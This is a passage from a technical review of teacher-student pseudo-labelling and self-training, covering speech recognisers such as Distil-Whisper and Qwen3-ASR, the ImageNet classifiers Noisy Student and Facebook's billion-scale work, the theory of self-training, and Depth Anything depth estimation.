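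The result is less dramatic than the paper's title suggests. About 440,000 of the training hours were YouTube videos, whose "human" labels were video transcripts that had passed a confidence filter. The teacher had also learned from 1.15 million hours of untranscribed speech. An extra round of training to reduce word errors brought the student trained on human labels down to a 5.5% error rate but did not help the student trained on the teacher's labels, which left a gap of 0.4 points. Hwang and colleagues attribute the benefit of the teacher's transcripts to their being more consistent than people's.

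New recordings helped a small student less than recordings from the teacher's own training data. The student had an error rate of 5.1% when trained on teacher transcripts of 27,000 hours of voice searches from that data. The rate was 5.4% with 900,000 hours of other voice searches and 5.5% with 150,000 more recent hours. Poor labels probably do not explain the difference, because a large student did almost equally well when trained on any of the three sets. Hwang and colleagues conclude that the small model is more sensitive to differences between the training speech and the test speech. All of these students still beat the one trained on the original labels.

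### Distil-Whisper

By the 2020s many recognisers were single networks with an encoder, which turns the sound into an internal representation, and a decoder, which writes the transcript one token at a time. Whisper, one such network, was trained on 680,000 hours of audio and accompanying text from the web. In *Distil-Whisper*, Gandhi, von Platen and Rush (2023) built a student from two of Whisper's 32 decoder layers and its entire encoder, which they left unchanged. The student has 756 million parameters, compared with the teacher's 1.55 billion, and runs 5.8 times as fast.

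Distil-Whisper trained its student on up to 21,770 hours of English speech from nine public collections. Whisper transcribed every recording, and the student learned to reproduce these transcripts as hard labels. A second loss term, weighted 0.8 against 1.0 for the hard-label term, trained the student to match Whisper's probabilities for each token. Adding this soft-label term lowered the error on unfamiliar recordings by 0.3 points.

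These recordings already had transcripts. Gandhi and colleagues replaced them with Whisper's, partly to get consistent formatting across the collections, but used the originals to filter Whisper's output. After removing differences in punctuation and spelling conventions, they calculated the word error rate of Whisper's transcript against the original and discarded the recording if the rate was above 10%. A recording of fewer than ten words was therefore kept only if the two transcripts matched exactly. The filter removed 45.4% of the data.

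Most of the benefit came from removing the worst transcripts. In short training runs, the error rates were:

| Highest error allowed | Data removed | Error, familiar recordings | Error, unfamiliar recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 14.8% | 9.1% |
| 80% | 6.2% | 13.5% | 7.5% |
| 20% | 24.2% | 13.1% | 7.3% |
| 10% | 45.4% | 12.6% | 7.4% |
| 5% | 60.3% | 12.6% | 7.3% |

On recordings from collections outside the training data, removing the worst 6.2% of transcripts gave nearly all the benefit of removing 60%. Stricter filtering helped only on new recordings from the collections in the training data. This may be because the filter favours transcripts that follow each collection's own conventions, such as whether to write down hesitations, and the test transcripts from those collections follow the same conventions.

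That would also help to explain why the finished student beat its teacher on familiar recordings:

| Test recordings | Whisper | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Short, familiar | 13.9% | 12.8% |
| Short, unfamiliar | 9.1% | 10.1% |
| Long, unfamiliar | 11.7% | 11.6% |

The student did better on seven of the 11 familiar sets, including telephone calls and meetings, and worse on audiobooks and Wikipedia articles read aloud. Among the unfamiliar sets, its error was 3.3% on one collection of financial meetings, compared with Whisper's 3.8%, but 6.3% on the read sentences of the FLEURS test, compared with Whisper's 4.2%. The near-tie on long recordings depends on a fast method that cuts them into overlapping pieces. Whisper's error was 10.4% with its original, slower method.

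The student needed far less speech than Amazon's did. Its error rate on unfamiliar recordings fell from 13.8% with 435 hours to 7.8% with 3,483 and 7.4% with 13,933. The remaining hours brought no improvement. The student reused Whisper's encoder, so only the small decoder had to be trained. A student with half the encoder's layers had an error rate three percentage points higher.

### Filtering without a reference transcript

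Distil-Whisper's filter needs a separate transcript of every recording, so it can't be used on unlabelled speech. *uDistil-Whisper* (2024) uses filters that need no human transcripts.

A second recogniser is a common substitute. For *Anatomy of Industrial Scale Multilingual ASR* (2024), the transcription company AssemblyAI ran two recognisers over its untranscribed speech and dropped recordings on which they differed by more than 20%, which left 1.62 million hours. *Typhoon ASR Real-time* (2026), which describes a recogniser for Thai, used three Whisper models. If at least two produced identical transcripts, that transcript went on to verification involving people. But models from the same family are likely to share mistakes, as Dong and colleagues' four teachers did.

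Requiring strict agreement between models also wastes data. *Empowering Low-Resource Language ASR via Large-Scale Pseudo Labeling* (2024) started with 28,616 hours of speech and kept only the 4,862 on which two models agreed exactly. Two further quality checks reduced this to 1,840 hours, or 6% of the original. The remaining recordings tend to be the easy ones, but Amazon's student gained most on difficult speech.

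Other filters check the transcript itself for signs of error. In *Granary*, Koluguri, Sekoyan and colleagues (2025) used Whisper to transcribe about a million hours of speech in 25 European languages. They removed recordings if Whisper detected the wrong language or if the transcript contained repeated phrases, implausibly long words, or too many or too few characters for the recording's length. They kept 643,000 hours overall, but only about 20% of the Bulgarian and Ukrainian in one collection.

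A recogniser trained on 14,000 hours of Koluguri and colleagues' English data had an error rate of 13.93% on FLEURS, compared with 15.77% for one trained on 23,500 hours selected by an earlier, less thorough filter. On most other tests the two had nearly the same error rate. Koluguri and colleagues had also transcribed the speech again and recovered sentences missing from the earlier transcripts, so the improvement can't be attributed to the filter alone.

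### Invented and repeated text

Whisper sometimes outputs words that nobody spoke, especially during silence or noise, or repeats the same phrase over and over. Researchers call this hallucination. In French it may output the subtitle credit "Sous-titrage Société Radio-Canada", and in English "Thank you very much".

Suppose a teacher transcribes 1,000 clips of applause as "Thank you very much". With hard labels, the loss treats those words as correct, so the student learns to output them for applause. It may learn this faster than it learns to transcribe real speech, because the same sound always comes with the same words. Corrections such as student-label mixing are therefore unlikely to help. Repetition also passes from teacher to student, because the decoder predicts each token partly from those before it. A transcript that repeats one phrase 20 times trains the student to keep repeating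 it.

Filtering the teacher's transcripts can keep a student from learning to invent text. An invented sentence usually pushes a transcript well past the 10% limit, so Distil-Whisper saw few of them in training. On long unfamiliar recordings, it produced an average of 18,503 repeated five-word sequences per test set, compared with Whisper's 23,792. It also added fewer words that nobody had said, equal to 2.1% of the words spoken, compared with 3.3% for Whisper. But it substituted wrong words more often, at 5.3% against 3.9%, which cancelled out nearly all the benefit.

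Developers who have no reference transcripts can remove silence from the audio before the teacher transcribes it. Koluguri and colleagues did this with a separate speech detector. They also listed the phrases Whisper most often hallucinated in each language so that they could discard any transcript containing one.

The discarded audio can also be useful. In *Canary-1B-v2 & Parakeet-TDT-0.6B-v3*, Sekoyan, Koluguri and colleagues (2025) added 36,000 hours of non-speech audio with empty transcripts to their training data, to teach their models to write nothing when there is no speech. They did so partly because the models might have inherited hallucinations from Whisper.

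A later stage of training can also penalise hallucinated text directly. *Qwen-Audio-3.0-ASR Technical Report* (Alibaba, 2026) describes a reinforcement-learning stage in which the model writes several transcripts of a recording and is scored on each. The penalty for hallucinated text grows with its length. The training set includes recordings of speakers who repeat themselves at length, because the model might otherwise learn to leave out genuine repetition.

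### Systems of 2025 and 2026

Some leading recognisers now train mostly on machine-transcribed speech. NVIDIA trained Canary-1B-v2 on the roughly 650,000 hours of speech in Granary, most of it transcribed by Whisper-large-v3, and on 227,000 hours of human-labelled data for recognition and translation. Sekoyan and colleagues report that Canary-1B-v2 is more accurate than Whisper-large-v3 on English and ten times as fast. The student therefore surpassed its teacher, though with the help of human labels.

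Chinese developers use far more speech. *Fun-ASR Technical Report* (2025) describes a first training stage on tens of millions of hours of audio, part of it labelled by several recognisers, including Whisper. Fun-ASR's successor, Qwen-Audio-3.0-ASR, also used tens of millions of hours. For one stage of about a million hours, its developers ran another recogniser over the speech and dropped recordings with an error rate above 30%. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained the encoder in *Qwen3-ASR Technical Report* on about 40 million hours of machine-transcribed speech, 40 times as much as Amazon used in 2019.

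The two 2026 reports give these word error rates for LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobooks with a "clean" and a harder "other" part, and for the English part of FLEURS:

| System | Date of report | LibriSpeech clean | LibriSpeech other | FLEURS English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-large-v3 | January 2026 | 1.51% | 3.97% | 4.08% |
| GPT-4o-Transcribe | January 2026 | 1.39% | 3.75% | 2.40% |
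| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | January 2026 | 1.63% | 3.38% | 3.35% |
| GPT-4o-Transcribe | September 2026 | 1.58% | 3.87% | 5.79% |
| Qwen-Audio-3.0-ASR | September 2026 | 1.19% | 2.24% | 4.17% |

OpenAI's GPT-4o-Transcribe appears in both reports, but its error on FLEURS is more than twice as high in one as in the other, so systems are comparable only within the same report. Shi and colleagues also note that on several public tests, recognisers have reached the limit set by errors in the human transcripts.

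The gap between Qwen3-ASR and Whisper is larger on difficult speech. On recordings of Chinese meetings, Qwen3-ASR's larger model had an error rate of 5.88%, compared with Whisper's 19.11%. Machine transcripts don't account for all of this gap, because Qwen3-ASR is built on a model that had already trained on large amounts of text, sound and images, and it was trained further with other speech data and reinforcement learning. The gains also don't extend to every language. On FLEURS recordings in 30 languages, its error rate was 12.60%, compared with Whisper's 8.16%. Most of the 40 million hours were in Chinese and English.

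## Image classifiers trained on millions of unlabelled photographs

Photographs are even easier to collect than speech, but most are useless for any particular classifier. A speech recogniser can transcribe any recording in its language, whereas an ImageNet classifier gives every picture one of a thousand labels, even if it shows none of the thousand things. In 2019, teams at Facebook and Google trained classifiers on huge collections of teacher-labelled photographs, and both teams first had to decide which photographs to keep.

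### Ranking photographs by class

In *Billion-scale semi-supervised learning for image classification* (2019), Yalniz, Jégou and colleagues at Facebook wanted to make networks of a given size, mainly the 25-million-parameter ResNet-50, as accurate as possible. They had ImageNet's 1.2 million labelled photographs and about 90 million unlabelled ones from YFCC100M, a public collection from the photo-sharing site Flickr.

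1. They trained a teacher with 829 million parameters on ImageNet.
2. The teacher scored every Flickr photograph, and they kept each photograph's ten highest-scoring classes.
3. For each class, they ranked the photographs by score and took the top 16,000. The student trained on the resulting 16 million examples, with the class as a hard label.
4. The student then trained on ImageNet's original labels, a step known as fine-tuning.

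Ranking within each class helps with rare things. Few people tag a photograph "African dwarf kingfisher", but a teacher can find plenty of candidates among 90 million pictures. These are the accuracies on ImageNet for three of the students:

| Student | Original labels only | Teacher's labels only | Teacher's labels, then original labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 70.6% | 68.7% | 72.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.4% | 75.9% | 79.1% |
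| ResNeXt-101 32x16 | 79.6% | 78.5% | 81.2% |

Before fine-tuning, every student trained on the 16 million machine-labelled photographs performed worse than a network trained directly on ImageNet's 1.2 million human-labelled ones. After fine-tuning on the human labels, the students performed better than that network. Longer training doesn't explain the gain, because direct training got slightly worse when Yalniz and colleagues extended it to the same length.

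The ResNet-50 student improved with better teachers until the teacher reached 79.6% accuracy. With ResNet-18 as the teacher, the student scored 75.7%, five points above its teacher but below the 76.4% it reached when trained directly. With another ResNet-50 as the teacher, a setup called self-training, it scored 77.6%.

Adding unlabelled photographs steadily improved results up to about 25 million, after which the gains diminished. ResNet-50 performed about as well with anywhere from 4,000 to 32,000 photographs per class, but taking more added lower-ranked photographs with too many wrong labels.

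To test the selection rule, Yalniz and colleagues drew three sets of 8 million photographs from a billion social-media pictures with hashtags related to ImageNet's classes. The student reached 79.2% accuracy when trained on the photographs ranked highest by the teacher, with equal numbers per class, and 78.4% when the numbers per class were realistic and very unequal. Photographs picked at random by hashtag, with equal numbers per class, gave only 76.8%, so the teacher's ranking mattered more than the balance.

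The paper's best-known figure is 81.2% for a ResNet-50 that used "one billion unlabelled images". Those images had hashtags, and the teacher had first trained on them with the hashtags as labels. A fairer baseline than 76.4% is therefore the 78.2% reached by a ResNet-50 trained directly on the hashtags and then on ImageNet.

### Noisy Student

In *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification* (2019), Xie, Luong and colleagues at Google wanted a student that was better than its teacher, and were willing to make it larger. Language-model researchers later studied a similar arrangement as weak-to-strong generalisation. The Google team started with JFT, a private Google collection of about 300 million photographs, and ignored its labels. A small ImageNet classifier labelled every photograph, and the team discarded those labelled with a confidence of 0.3 or less. They kept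 up to 130,000 photographs per class, choosing those labelled with the highest confidence, and duplicated some where a class had too few. This gave 130 million examples from 81 million different photographs.

The teacher labels each clean photograph with soft labels. The student then has to reproduce those labels under three kinds of noise. Random distortions rotate, shift or recolour the photograph, dropout switches off some of the student's units, and "stochastic depth" skips some of its layers. A student might see a fox tilted and darkened and have to match what the teacher predicted for the original picture. Without noise, a student of the same design could copy the teacher exactly, and the soft labels would then have nothing more to teach it. (Showing both models the same distorted picture can also work if training is very long.)

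The student trains on ImageNet's original labels at the same time, then becomes the teacher for the next round. The largest network, EfficientNet-L2, has 480 million parameters:

| Training of EfficientNet-L2 | Teacher's accuracy | Teacher-labelled photographs per original one | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels only | none | none | 85.5% |
| Round 1 | 85.0% | 14 | 87.6% |
| Round 2 | 87.6% | 14 | 88.1% |
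| Round 3 | 88.1% | 28 | 88.4% |

The loss is an average over the original and teacher-labelled photographs, so the mixing weight was about 93% in the first two rounds and 97% in the third. That change may account for some of the gain in the third round. In a separate test with equal numbers of original and teacher-labelled photographs, an L2 student scored 86.7%, slightly below its teacher's 87.0%. With three teacher-labelled photographs for each original one, it scored 87.4%.

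Most of the gap between Facebook's 81.2% and Google's 88.4% comes from the different networks they used. When ResNet-50 was both teacher and student, one round of training raised its accuracy from 76.4% to 77.6% with Facebook's method and from 77.6% to 78.9% with Google's. The photographs and training schedules differed, but these figures give no reason to think either method was much better.

Xie and colleagues tested the noise on a mid-sized network, EfficientNet-B5. They removed it only for the teacher-labelled photographs, so the student still had its usual protection against overfitting the original labels. The two columns use different distortions, so only figures in the same column are comparable:

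| Training of EfficientNet-B5 | 1.3 million unlabelled | 130 million unlabelled |
|---|---|---|
| Original labels only | 83.3% | 84.0% |
| Noisy student | 83.9% | 85.1% |
| No distortion of photographs | 83.6% | 84.6% |
| No noise at all | 83.2% | 84.3% |
| Noise in the teacher too | 83.7% | 84.4% |

Noise accounted for all of the gain with 1.3 million photographs and about three-quarters of it with 130 million. Xie and colleagues suggest that the remaining 0.3 points came from the randomness of training itself.

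The amount of data mattered less than the paper's summary implies. EfficientNet-B4 scored 83.2% with the original labels, 83.4% with about 1 million teacher-labelled examples, 83.9% with 8 million and 84.0% with 130 million. Larger networks might benefit more from the examples beyond the first 8 million. Balancing the classes added 0.3 points for the two smallest networks and nothing for EfficientNet-B3.

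Hard and soft labels both worked well for photographs that the teacher labelled confidently. For low-confidence photographs, soft labels still helped, but hard labels could make the student worse than a model trained directly. Many of those photographs probably show none of the thousand classes, and a soft label can spread the probability over many classes instead of assigning the photograph to one. With a larger teacher, however, hard labels did as well as soft labels or slightly better.

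Xie and colleagues also trained students in Facebook's order, first on the teacher's labels and then on the original ones. On four small networks, this added at most 0.3 points over training on the original labels alone, while training on both sets of labels together added 0.4 to 0.7. Facebook's much larger gains came with a teacher far bigger than the student. A big teacher also helped Google's small networks. EfficientNet-B4 reached 84.4% with itself as the teacher and 85.3% with the final EfficientNet-L2 as the teacher.

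### Altered and unusual photographs

The biggest improvements were on photographs unlike ImageNet's. Xie and colleagues used three public test sets. ImageNet-A contains real photographs that classifiers of the time found very hard. ImageNet-C adds blur, snow, fog and similar damage to photographs. ImageNet-P changes each photograph gradually and measures how often the classifier's answer flips, on a scale where an older network, AlexNet, scores 100.

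| Test | L2, original labels only | L2, Noisy Student |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (accuracy) | 85.5% | 88.4% |
| ImageNet-A (accuracy) | 49.6% | 83.7% |
| ImageNet-C (accuracy) | 66.6% | 77.8% |
| ImageNet-P (flip score, lower is better) | 27.2 | 14.2 |

Errors fell by a fifth on ordinary ImageNet and by two-thirds on ImageNet-A. The directly trained network was also trained on distorted photographs, so distortion alone can't explain the difference. The far wider range of pictures in JFT probably helped the student.

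Xie and colleagues describe removing ImageNet's test photographs from JFT but don't mention a similar check for ImageNet-A, so some of ImageNet-A's photographs may have been in JFT. As with Tiny Images, though, any leaked photographs would have had only the teacher's labels.

The student was also more robust to attacks that alter pixels to fool the classifier. Under a simple one-step attack with small alterations, its accuracy was 11 points higher than the directly trained network's, and the advantage grew with larger alterations. Under a stronger ten-step attack, the student's accuracy was only 4.4%, compared with 1.1% for the directly trained network.

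### How such classifiers are trained now

These scores were records at the time, but developers now build image classifiers differently. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 7 billion parameters on unlabelled photographs by self-supervision, in which the training signal comes from the images themselves. The network turns a photograph into features, lists of numbers that describe the whole picture and each small patch of it. Developers can leave the network unchanged and train only a linear classifier on its features, which gets about 88% on ImageNet. *MoE-ViE* (2026) reports 88.85% with this kind of classifier, against 86.39% to 88.80% for four other recent networks. The best of these scores is only slightly higher than Noisy Student's 88.4%, and Siméoni and colleagues say ImageNet accuracy has reached a plateau. The advantage of the newer networks is that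 the same features also work for many other tasks, such as outlining objects.

Teachers still label unlabelled photographs, but the labels are now usually features instead of classes. DINOv3's large network taught students of 21 million to about 800 million parameters. In *Efficient Universal Perception Encoder* (Zhu, Suri and colleagues, 2026), three teachers with different strengths first train a student of 1.9 billion parameters, which then teaches much smaller ones. Zhu and colleagues found that small students did poorly when they learned from several teachers directly, probably because they lacked the capacity to reconcile the teachers' features. *C-RADIOv4 (Tech Report)* (2026) also combines three teachers, including DINOv3 and SAM 3. Adding SAM 3 didn't raise the student's benchmark scores, but it lets the student replace the part of SAM 3 that processes images.

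### How neighbouring photographs correct a teacher

A student is more accurate than its teacher when it corrects more mistakes than it adds. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020) prove in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* that this happens if similar photographs are connected in the right way. They call two photographs neighbours if small permitted alterations, such as cropping or brightening, can turn both into the same picture.

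Suppose there are ten photographs of foxes. Each has four neighbours, and a chain of neighbours connects any two. The teacher labels nine of them "fox" and one "cat". The student is trained to agree with the teacher as often as possible while giving neighbours the same answer. If it answers "cat" for the odd photograph, it must also answer "cat" for that photograph's neighbours, then for theirs, until it contradicts the teacher on nine photographs, whereas answering "fox" for all ten contradicts the teacher on only one. The best student therefore corrects the mistake without being told which label was wrong.

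This fails if the mislabelled images are neighbours only of each other. Suppose three of the ten are arctic foxes like this, and the teacher labels all three "cat". The student can copy all three mistakes and still give every image the same label as its neighbours.

The expansion assumption rules out such islands. Let $P_i(V)$ be the share of class $i$ that lies in a set of photographs $V$, and let $N(V)$ be that set together with all its neighbours. For every $V$ no larger than the share of mistakes in the teacher's worst class, the assumption requires

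$$P_i(N(V)) \ge \min\big(c\,P_i(V),\,1\big).$$

In the first example $c$ is 5, because each photograph has four neighbours besides itself. For the island it is 1. The theorem needs $c$ to be above 3 and the teacher to be wrong on less than a third of every class. It also needs the classes to be well separated, so that only a small share $\mu$ of photographs can be altered into a picture of another class. Then

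$$\text{student error} \le \frac{2}{c-1}\,\text{teacher error} + \frac{2c}{c-1}\,\mu.$$

With a teacher that is wrong on 10% of each class, a $c$ of 5 and a $\mu$ of 1%, the student's error is at most 7.5%. If $\mu$ is 2%, the bound rises to 10%, the same as the teacher's error, and no longer guarantees an improvement. The theorem also caps $c$ at one divided by the teacher's highest error rate on any class. If the teacher is wrong on 30% of each class, $c$ is therefore at most 3.33, and the bound can't fall below about 26%.

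The proof requires the student to be consistent under every permitted alteration, while Noisy Student only samples some at random. A bigger difference between theory and practice is that real training photographs are almost never close enough to be neighbours. The assumption is about all the photographs that could exist, so the network has to generalise from those it has seen. Wei and colleagues checked this with an image generator. Typical misclassified images had correctly classified neighbours among all the images the generator could produce, but the nearest of 100,000 training images were much further away. Because the network generalises, the amount of unlabelled data doesn't have to grow exponentially with the number of features, unlike in earlier guarantees based on comparing nearby examples.

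If much of the correction comes from neighbouring images, unlabelled images should help even without a strong teacher. *Distilling Pathology Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification* (2026) tested this on microscope images of dividing cells. Retraining a ResNet-18 on unlabelled target images labelled by a large teacher improved it more than any other step. Retraining on the same images without the large teacher gave 75% to 96% of that improvement. For ConvNeXt-T, a stronger student, the share was 57%, and the large teacher made a clear difference. Part of the benefit may have come from the students adapting to new scanners, which wouldn't apply to unlabelled images from the original source.

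### Linear students that beat their teachers

A student can predict more accurately than its teacher even in linear regression, without image alterations or deep networks. *Prediction-Only Distillation in Linear and Logistic Regression*, from July 2026, studies a student trained only on new inputs and the teacher's predictions for them. Both models use ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients. If the teacher's penalty was too weak, its coefficients partly reflect noise in the original labels. The student's penalty shrinks the coefficients further, which can remove more noise than signal. If the teacher's penalty was too strong, further shrinking makes the predictions worse.

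A safer option is to combine the two models' predictions:

$$f_{\text{mix}} = (1-\xi)\,f_{\text{teacher}} + \xi\,f_{\text{student}}$$

Let $R_T$ and $R_S$ be the mean squared errors of the teacher and student, and $C$ the average product of their errors on the same input. The best weight and the resulting error are

$$\xi^* = \frac{R_T - C}{R_T + R_S - 2C}, \qquad R_{\text{mix}} = R_T - \frac{(R_T - C)^2}{R_T + R_S - 2C}.$$

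Suppose the teacher's error is 1.00, the student's is 0.95 and $C$ is 0.90. The best weight on the student's prediction is 0.67, and the combined error is 0.93. If the student is instead worse than the teacher, with an error of 1.20, and $C$ is 1.05, the best weight is −0.5 and the combined error is 0.975. The negative weight moves the prediction away from the student's, which undoes some of the teacher's excessive shrinking.

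With large samples, the best weighted combination of the teacher's and student's predictions beats the teacher for almost every pair of penalties. This can hold even when the new inputs are random noise. But more unlabelled data doesn't always help, and unlabelled data can't show which weight is best. The best weight on the student is 0 if the true labels are the teacher's predictions plus noise, and 1 if they are the student's predictions plus noise. The inputs and predictions are identical in both cases, so a developer needs a few true labels to choose the weight.

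The paper also tested linear classifiers on CIFAR-100 features, with a fifth of the teacher's training labels corrupted:

| Penalty (both models) | Teacher | Student | Best combination | Weight on student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 52.9% | 55.0% | 55.6% | 2.1 |
| 0.01 | 54.0% | 57.3% | 57.4% | 0.9 |
| 0.1 | 57.7% | 47.3% | 59.0% | −17.8 |
| 1 | 35.9% | 2.3% | 43.1% | −20.0 |

The student did up to 3.3 points better than a teacher whose penalty was too weak, but a teacher with the penalty raised to 0.1 did slightly better than any student. Only the combination beat the best teacher. In the last row, −20 was the lowest weight tested, so a lower one might have done better.

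For logistic regression, the paper analyses an idealised problem with two classes in which all the examples of a class are equally similar to one another. The student in effect averages the labels of similar examples. If few of the teacher's labels are wrong, the correct ones outweigh them and the student gets every example right. When the share of wrong labels is closer to 50%, the averaging is too weak to change any answers, so the student is only as accurate as its teacher. Above 50%, the wrong labels outweigh the correct ones and the student gets every example wrong.

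### When more rounds reinforce mistakes

The same averaging explains why repeated rounds can help at first and then do harm. In *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts*, Wu, Yang and Sun (2026) study linear regression in which each student trains only on new inputs labelled by the previous model. Because there are more features than examples, a student can't recover all of its teacher's coefficients. Each round therefore loses some of the noise the first model learned and some of the signal.

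They give exact formulas for a case in which the outcome depends on a single direction in the data. Suppose the inputs vary 25 times as much in that direction as in any other, there are two features per example, the true coefficient is 1 and the label noise has a variance of 4. The formulas then give these errors:

| Rounds after the first model | Error from lost signal | Error from noise | Total |
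|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 4.04 | 4.07 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 2.05 | 2.19 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 1.09 |
| 5 | 1.10 | 0.18 | 1.28 |
| 10 | 3.07 | 0.04 | 3.11 |

Three rounds are best here. After many more, the total error approaches 25, the error of a model that always predicts zero. When the signal is stronger, more rounds are best, and Wu and colleagues show how to estimate the best number from the data.

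Facebook and Google both used the original labels in every round. Accuracy was still rising in Google's third round, and a second round of self-training at Facebook added 0.3 points for ResNet-50 and 0.7 for a larger network. Neither team ran enough rounds to show when the gains would stop.

In classification, a model's confidence in a mistake can also grow with each round, which researchers call confirmation bias. Suppose a teacher gives photographs of arctic foxes a 55% probability of being cats. Hard labels mark them as cats, and the student trained on those labels might put the probability at 90% when it becomes the next teacher. A confidence filter that rejected these photographs in the first round would then accept them.

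*Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019) measured how a network's own labelling mistakes affect its training on CIFAR-10, where the network kept relabelling the unlabelled images as it trained. With 500 original labels, its error was 52.44%. Including at least 16 originally labelled images in every batch reduced this to 35.08%, training on blends of two images and their labels reduced it to 32.10%, and doing both reduced it to 13.68%. With 4,000 original labels, the error was only 11.40% without either measure, so the problem is much worse when the network's first labels are poor.

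Mistakes also tend to favour some classes over others. *Debiased Learning from Naturally Imbalanced Pseudo-Labels* (2022) found that a network's labels for unlabelled images were very unbalanced even when the labelled and unlabelled images were both evenly split between classes. This was partly because the network kept labelling images of one class as a similar one. Later training reinforced the imbalance and almost never reversed it. Choosing equal numbers of photographs per class, as Facebook and Google did, limits the imbalance but can't correct wrong labels.

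Training too long on each set of labels makes later sets less accurate. *Iterative Self-Learning for Expressive Text-to-Speech Synthesis* (2026) labelled emotion and emphasis in speech in repeated rounds. With 50 passes over the data per round, the labels became less accurate than the first model's. When only 1% of the data had original emphasis labels, the F1 score for emphasis, which combines missed cases and false alarms, fell from about 0.45 to 0.24. Ten passes per round kept the labels stable.

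*Meta Pseudo Labels* (2020) keeps updating the teacher according to how well its student does on the original labels. The teacher can then change labels that harm the student before the student has fully learned them. Keeping old data also helps, at least for models that generate their own training data. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) reviews proofs that such models get worse without limit if each round's data replaces the previous round's, but that the damage stays bounded if new data is added to all the earlier data.

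## Depth estimation with a teacher trained on rendered scenes

Facebook's and Google's teachers learned from photographs and then labelled more photographs. In depth estimation, however, the images with the best labels are computer-rendered scenes, so unlabelled photographs also show the student what the real world looks like.

A depth model estimates, for every pixel of a single photograph, how far away the surface is. One photograph can't settle absolute size, since a doll's house seen up close can look like a real house. Many models therefore predict relative depth, which is right except for an unknown scale and shift. *Depth Anything* (2024) works with inverse depth (one divided by the distance) and rescales both the prediction and the label before comparing them:

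$$\hat d_i = \frac{d_i - m}{s}, \qquad m = \operatorname{median}(d), \qquad s = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i |d_i - m|$$

Suppose the labels for five pixels are 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8, and the student predicts 7, 11, 13, 15 and 19. After normalisation, both sets become −1.875, −0.625, 0, 0.625 and 1.875, so the loss is zero even though every prediction is twice the label plus three. The usual accuracy score is the share of pixels whose estimated depth, after a similar alignment, is within a factor of 1.25 of the measured depth.

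### Measured and rendered labels

People can't label depth pixel by pixel, so the original labels for real photographs come from measurement. *Depth Anything V2* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2024) describes the errors in these labels. Depth sensors misread glass. Stereo matching, which compares two views of a scene, fails on blank walls and repeated patterns, and reconstruction from many photographs fails when something moves. The labels also tend to smooth over thin objects such as chair legs and branches, and models trained on them make the same mistakes.

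A graphics program can record the exact distance to every surface it draws, including leaves and glass vases. But rendered images have cleaner colours and tidier layouts than photographs, and they cover only the scenes that somebody has built, which include many living rooms and streets but few crowds.

### The first version

The first Depth Anything model used 1.5 million labelled images, about a quarter of them rendered, and 62 million unlabelled photographs. The teacher trained on the labelled images, and the student then trained on both, with two teacher-labelled photographs for every labelled image.

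Training on the labelled images alone gave an average relative depth error of 18.0% over six test sets, and adding 62 million teacher-labelled photographs at first reduced it only to 17.9%. *Depth Anything* suggests that the teacher and student made the same mistakes because they had the same design and pretraining. Distorting the student's photographs, much as Noisy Student did, reduced the error to 17.3%. The distortions included changing colours, adding blur and pasting part of one photograph into another. Adding a loss that kept the student's features close to those of its pretrained encoder reduced the error further, to 16.7%.

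### Depth Anything V2

For the second version, Yang and colleagues dropped the measured labels and separated the two kinds of image completely:

1. They trained a teacher with 1.3 billion parameters on 595,000 rendered images, going through them about 17 times.
2. The teacher labelled the same 62 million photographs.
3. They trained students of four sizes on the photographs alone, for about one and a half passes. In each photograph, the loss ignored the 10% of the image where student and teacher differed most, since the teacher was more likely to be wrong there.

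The teacher's training data may not have been purely artificial. BlendedMVS, one of the five rendered collections, supplied about a fifth of the images, and *MoGe-3* (2026) counts it among its real or reconstructed datasets.

To test the students, Yang and colleagues collected about 2,000 pairs of points in 1,000 varied pictures and had annotators decide which point in each pair was closer. They call this test DA-2K. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each model got right:

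| Model | Parameters | Rendered images, exact labels | Both | Photographs, teacher's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 25 million | 89.8 | 94.1 | 95.3 |
| Base | 98 million | 92.9 | 96.7 | 97.0 |
| Large | 335 million | 96.0 | 97.3 | 97.1 |
| Giant | 1.3 billion | 97.4 (the teacher) | not reported | 97.4 |

The small model made fewer than half as many errors when trained on photographs with the teacher's imperfect labels as when trained on rendered images with exact labels. Adding the rendered images back made the two smaller models slightly worse.

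The last row casts some doubt on the idea that the photographs made up for the shift from rendered to real images. A giant student trained on 62 million photographs did no better than its teacher, which had trained only on rendered images, and the two were never more than half a point apart on five standard test sets. By these measures, the photographs mainly helped small models copy what the giant could already do. But Yang and colleagues show two pictures on which adding the photographs improved the result, so the tests may miss some gains. They don't report results for a small student taught by a small teacher, which would show how much the photographs contribute without a stronger model to label them.

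Photographs of the same kind of scene as the test set improved the small student's accuracy, and so did more varied photographs. On NYUv2, a test set of indoor rooms, adding 9.8 million indoor photographs to the rendered images raised accuracy from 92.8% to 97.0%. On KITTI, a test set of street scenes, adding 8.2 million driving photographs raised accuracy from 88.9% to 91.6%, while adding the general collection ImageNet-21K instead raised it to 92.3%. All eight collections together, 62 million photographs in total, gave 97.1% on NYUv2 and 92.8% on KITTI. Training for just as long on a single collection of 11 million photographs gave 94.8% and 91.5%.

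### Teacher labels against measured ones

Yang and colleagues also trained one model on a photograph collection called DIML with its own labels, and another on the same photographs with the teacher's labels. The first got 80.2% of the DA-2K pairs right and the second got 89.7%. The teacher's labels also raised accuracy on all five standard test sets, by 0.8 to 3.9 points. Yang and colleagues call DIML's labels "manual", but *Depth Anything* lists them as the product of stereo matching, so the comparison was with a measuring method rather than human judgement. They also give DIML as an example of coarse labels, and the teacher's labels would have had less of an advantage over better measurements.

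When Yang and colleagues added one collection of real images with measured depth labels to the teacher's rendered images, the predicted depth maps visibly lost fine detail, even though the real images made up only 5% of the total.

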